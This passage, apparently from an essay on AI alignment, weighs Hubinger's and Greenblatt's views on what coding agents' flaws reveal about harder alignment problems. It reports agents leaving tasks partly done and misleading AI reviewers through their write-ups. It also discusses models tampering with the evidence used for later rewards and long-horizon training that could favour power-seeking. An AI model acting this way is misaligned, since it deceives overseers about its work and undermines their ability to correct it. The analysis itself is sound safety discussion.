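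People can also still check code. Hubinger thinks most current models are fairly well aligned, but he worries about later ones because people may no longer be able to check what they do. When people can read a record of a model's actions and tell whether they were bad, they have what he calls ground truth, and they can keep correcting the training until the fault goes away. If a system were smarter than its overseers, some problems would be too subtle or complex for them to recognise. He says this has not really happened yet. People sometimes need another model's help to read a record, but only because it is so long.

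By this argument, the quality gap arose while overseers could still find and correct the fault, so it provides little evidence about the harder problem Hubinger has in mind. In practice, though, people don't always check the code they could check. Teams already merge many changes that nobody has read, and Greenblatt finds that the AI reviewers he uses are sometimes misled by the write-ups of the agents they review.

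Companies also have a reason to fix these problems because customers pay for better code. Opus 4.7 came out within days of Greenblatt's essay, and a commenter who tried it found that it left tasks partly done less often. The same commenter had heard at least a month earlier that Anthropic had given its suppliers of training tasks new rules to prevent some of these behaviours. Greenblatt estimates about a 70% chance that the problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they will almost disappear.

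He doubts that such repairs will carry over to the work he cares about most. A company could collect better labels for commercially important tasks that are fairly easy to verify, but this might do nothing for research that experts cannot easily judge. He advises people who work on safety to concentrate on that research and leave mundane misalignment in software engineering mostly to the companies. Customers can complain only about faults they notice, although a developer might well notice that a whole project had become more pleasant to work on without being able to say why.

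Hubinger considers it especially dangerous to train AI systems heavily on tasks that involve influencing the world over a long period. He expects such training to favour agents that gather resources and power, and early in 2024 he gave it a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic. Most coding tasks are short and self-contained, so the absence of long-term scheming in coding agents is weak evidence about systems trained to, say, run a business.

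Rewarding agents for what happens to their code later carries a risk. Greenblatt warns that training on long-running work in the real world may teach models to pursue apparent success over longer periods, including by tampering with the evidence used to decide the later reward. The risk is much lower if the reward is based on a follow-on task in a closed test environment rather than on what happens in a live project.

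### The same facts as reassurance and as warning

If alignment is mainly a matter of finding faults and training them away, the ease of checking code is good news. Hubinger compares the difficulty in that case to building a steam engine, and expects developers to succeed. He also thinks alignment could be as hard as the Apollo programme, and that the evidence so far has done little to rule this out. Success with code would not rule it out either, because coding does not involve the part of alignment he expects to be hard.

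Continued failure to get agents to write maintainable code is more worrying because people can read the result and customers will pay for it. If developers tried hard for several generations of models and still failed, they would seem unlikely to do better with research that nobody can judge. But the published work on rewarding code quality is recent and has had some success, so at present the gap may reflect what companies chose to train for more than what they are able to fix.

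Sam's complaint about one-sided updating applies here too. Someone who would dismiss the closing of the quality gap as the result of commercial pressure cannot treat its persistence as strong evidence about alignment in general, unless they can show that the pressure existed and failed. Greenblatt's forecast allows that ordinary coding problems could disappear while similar ones persist in work that is very hard to check. If he is right, even fixing the coding problems completely would not settle whether alignment lags capability more generally.
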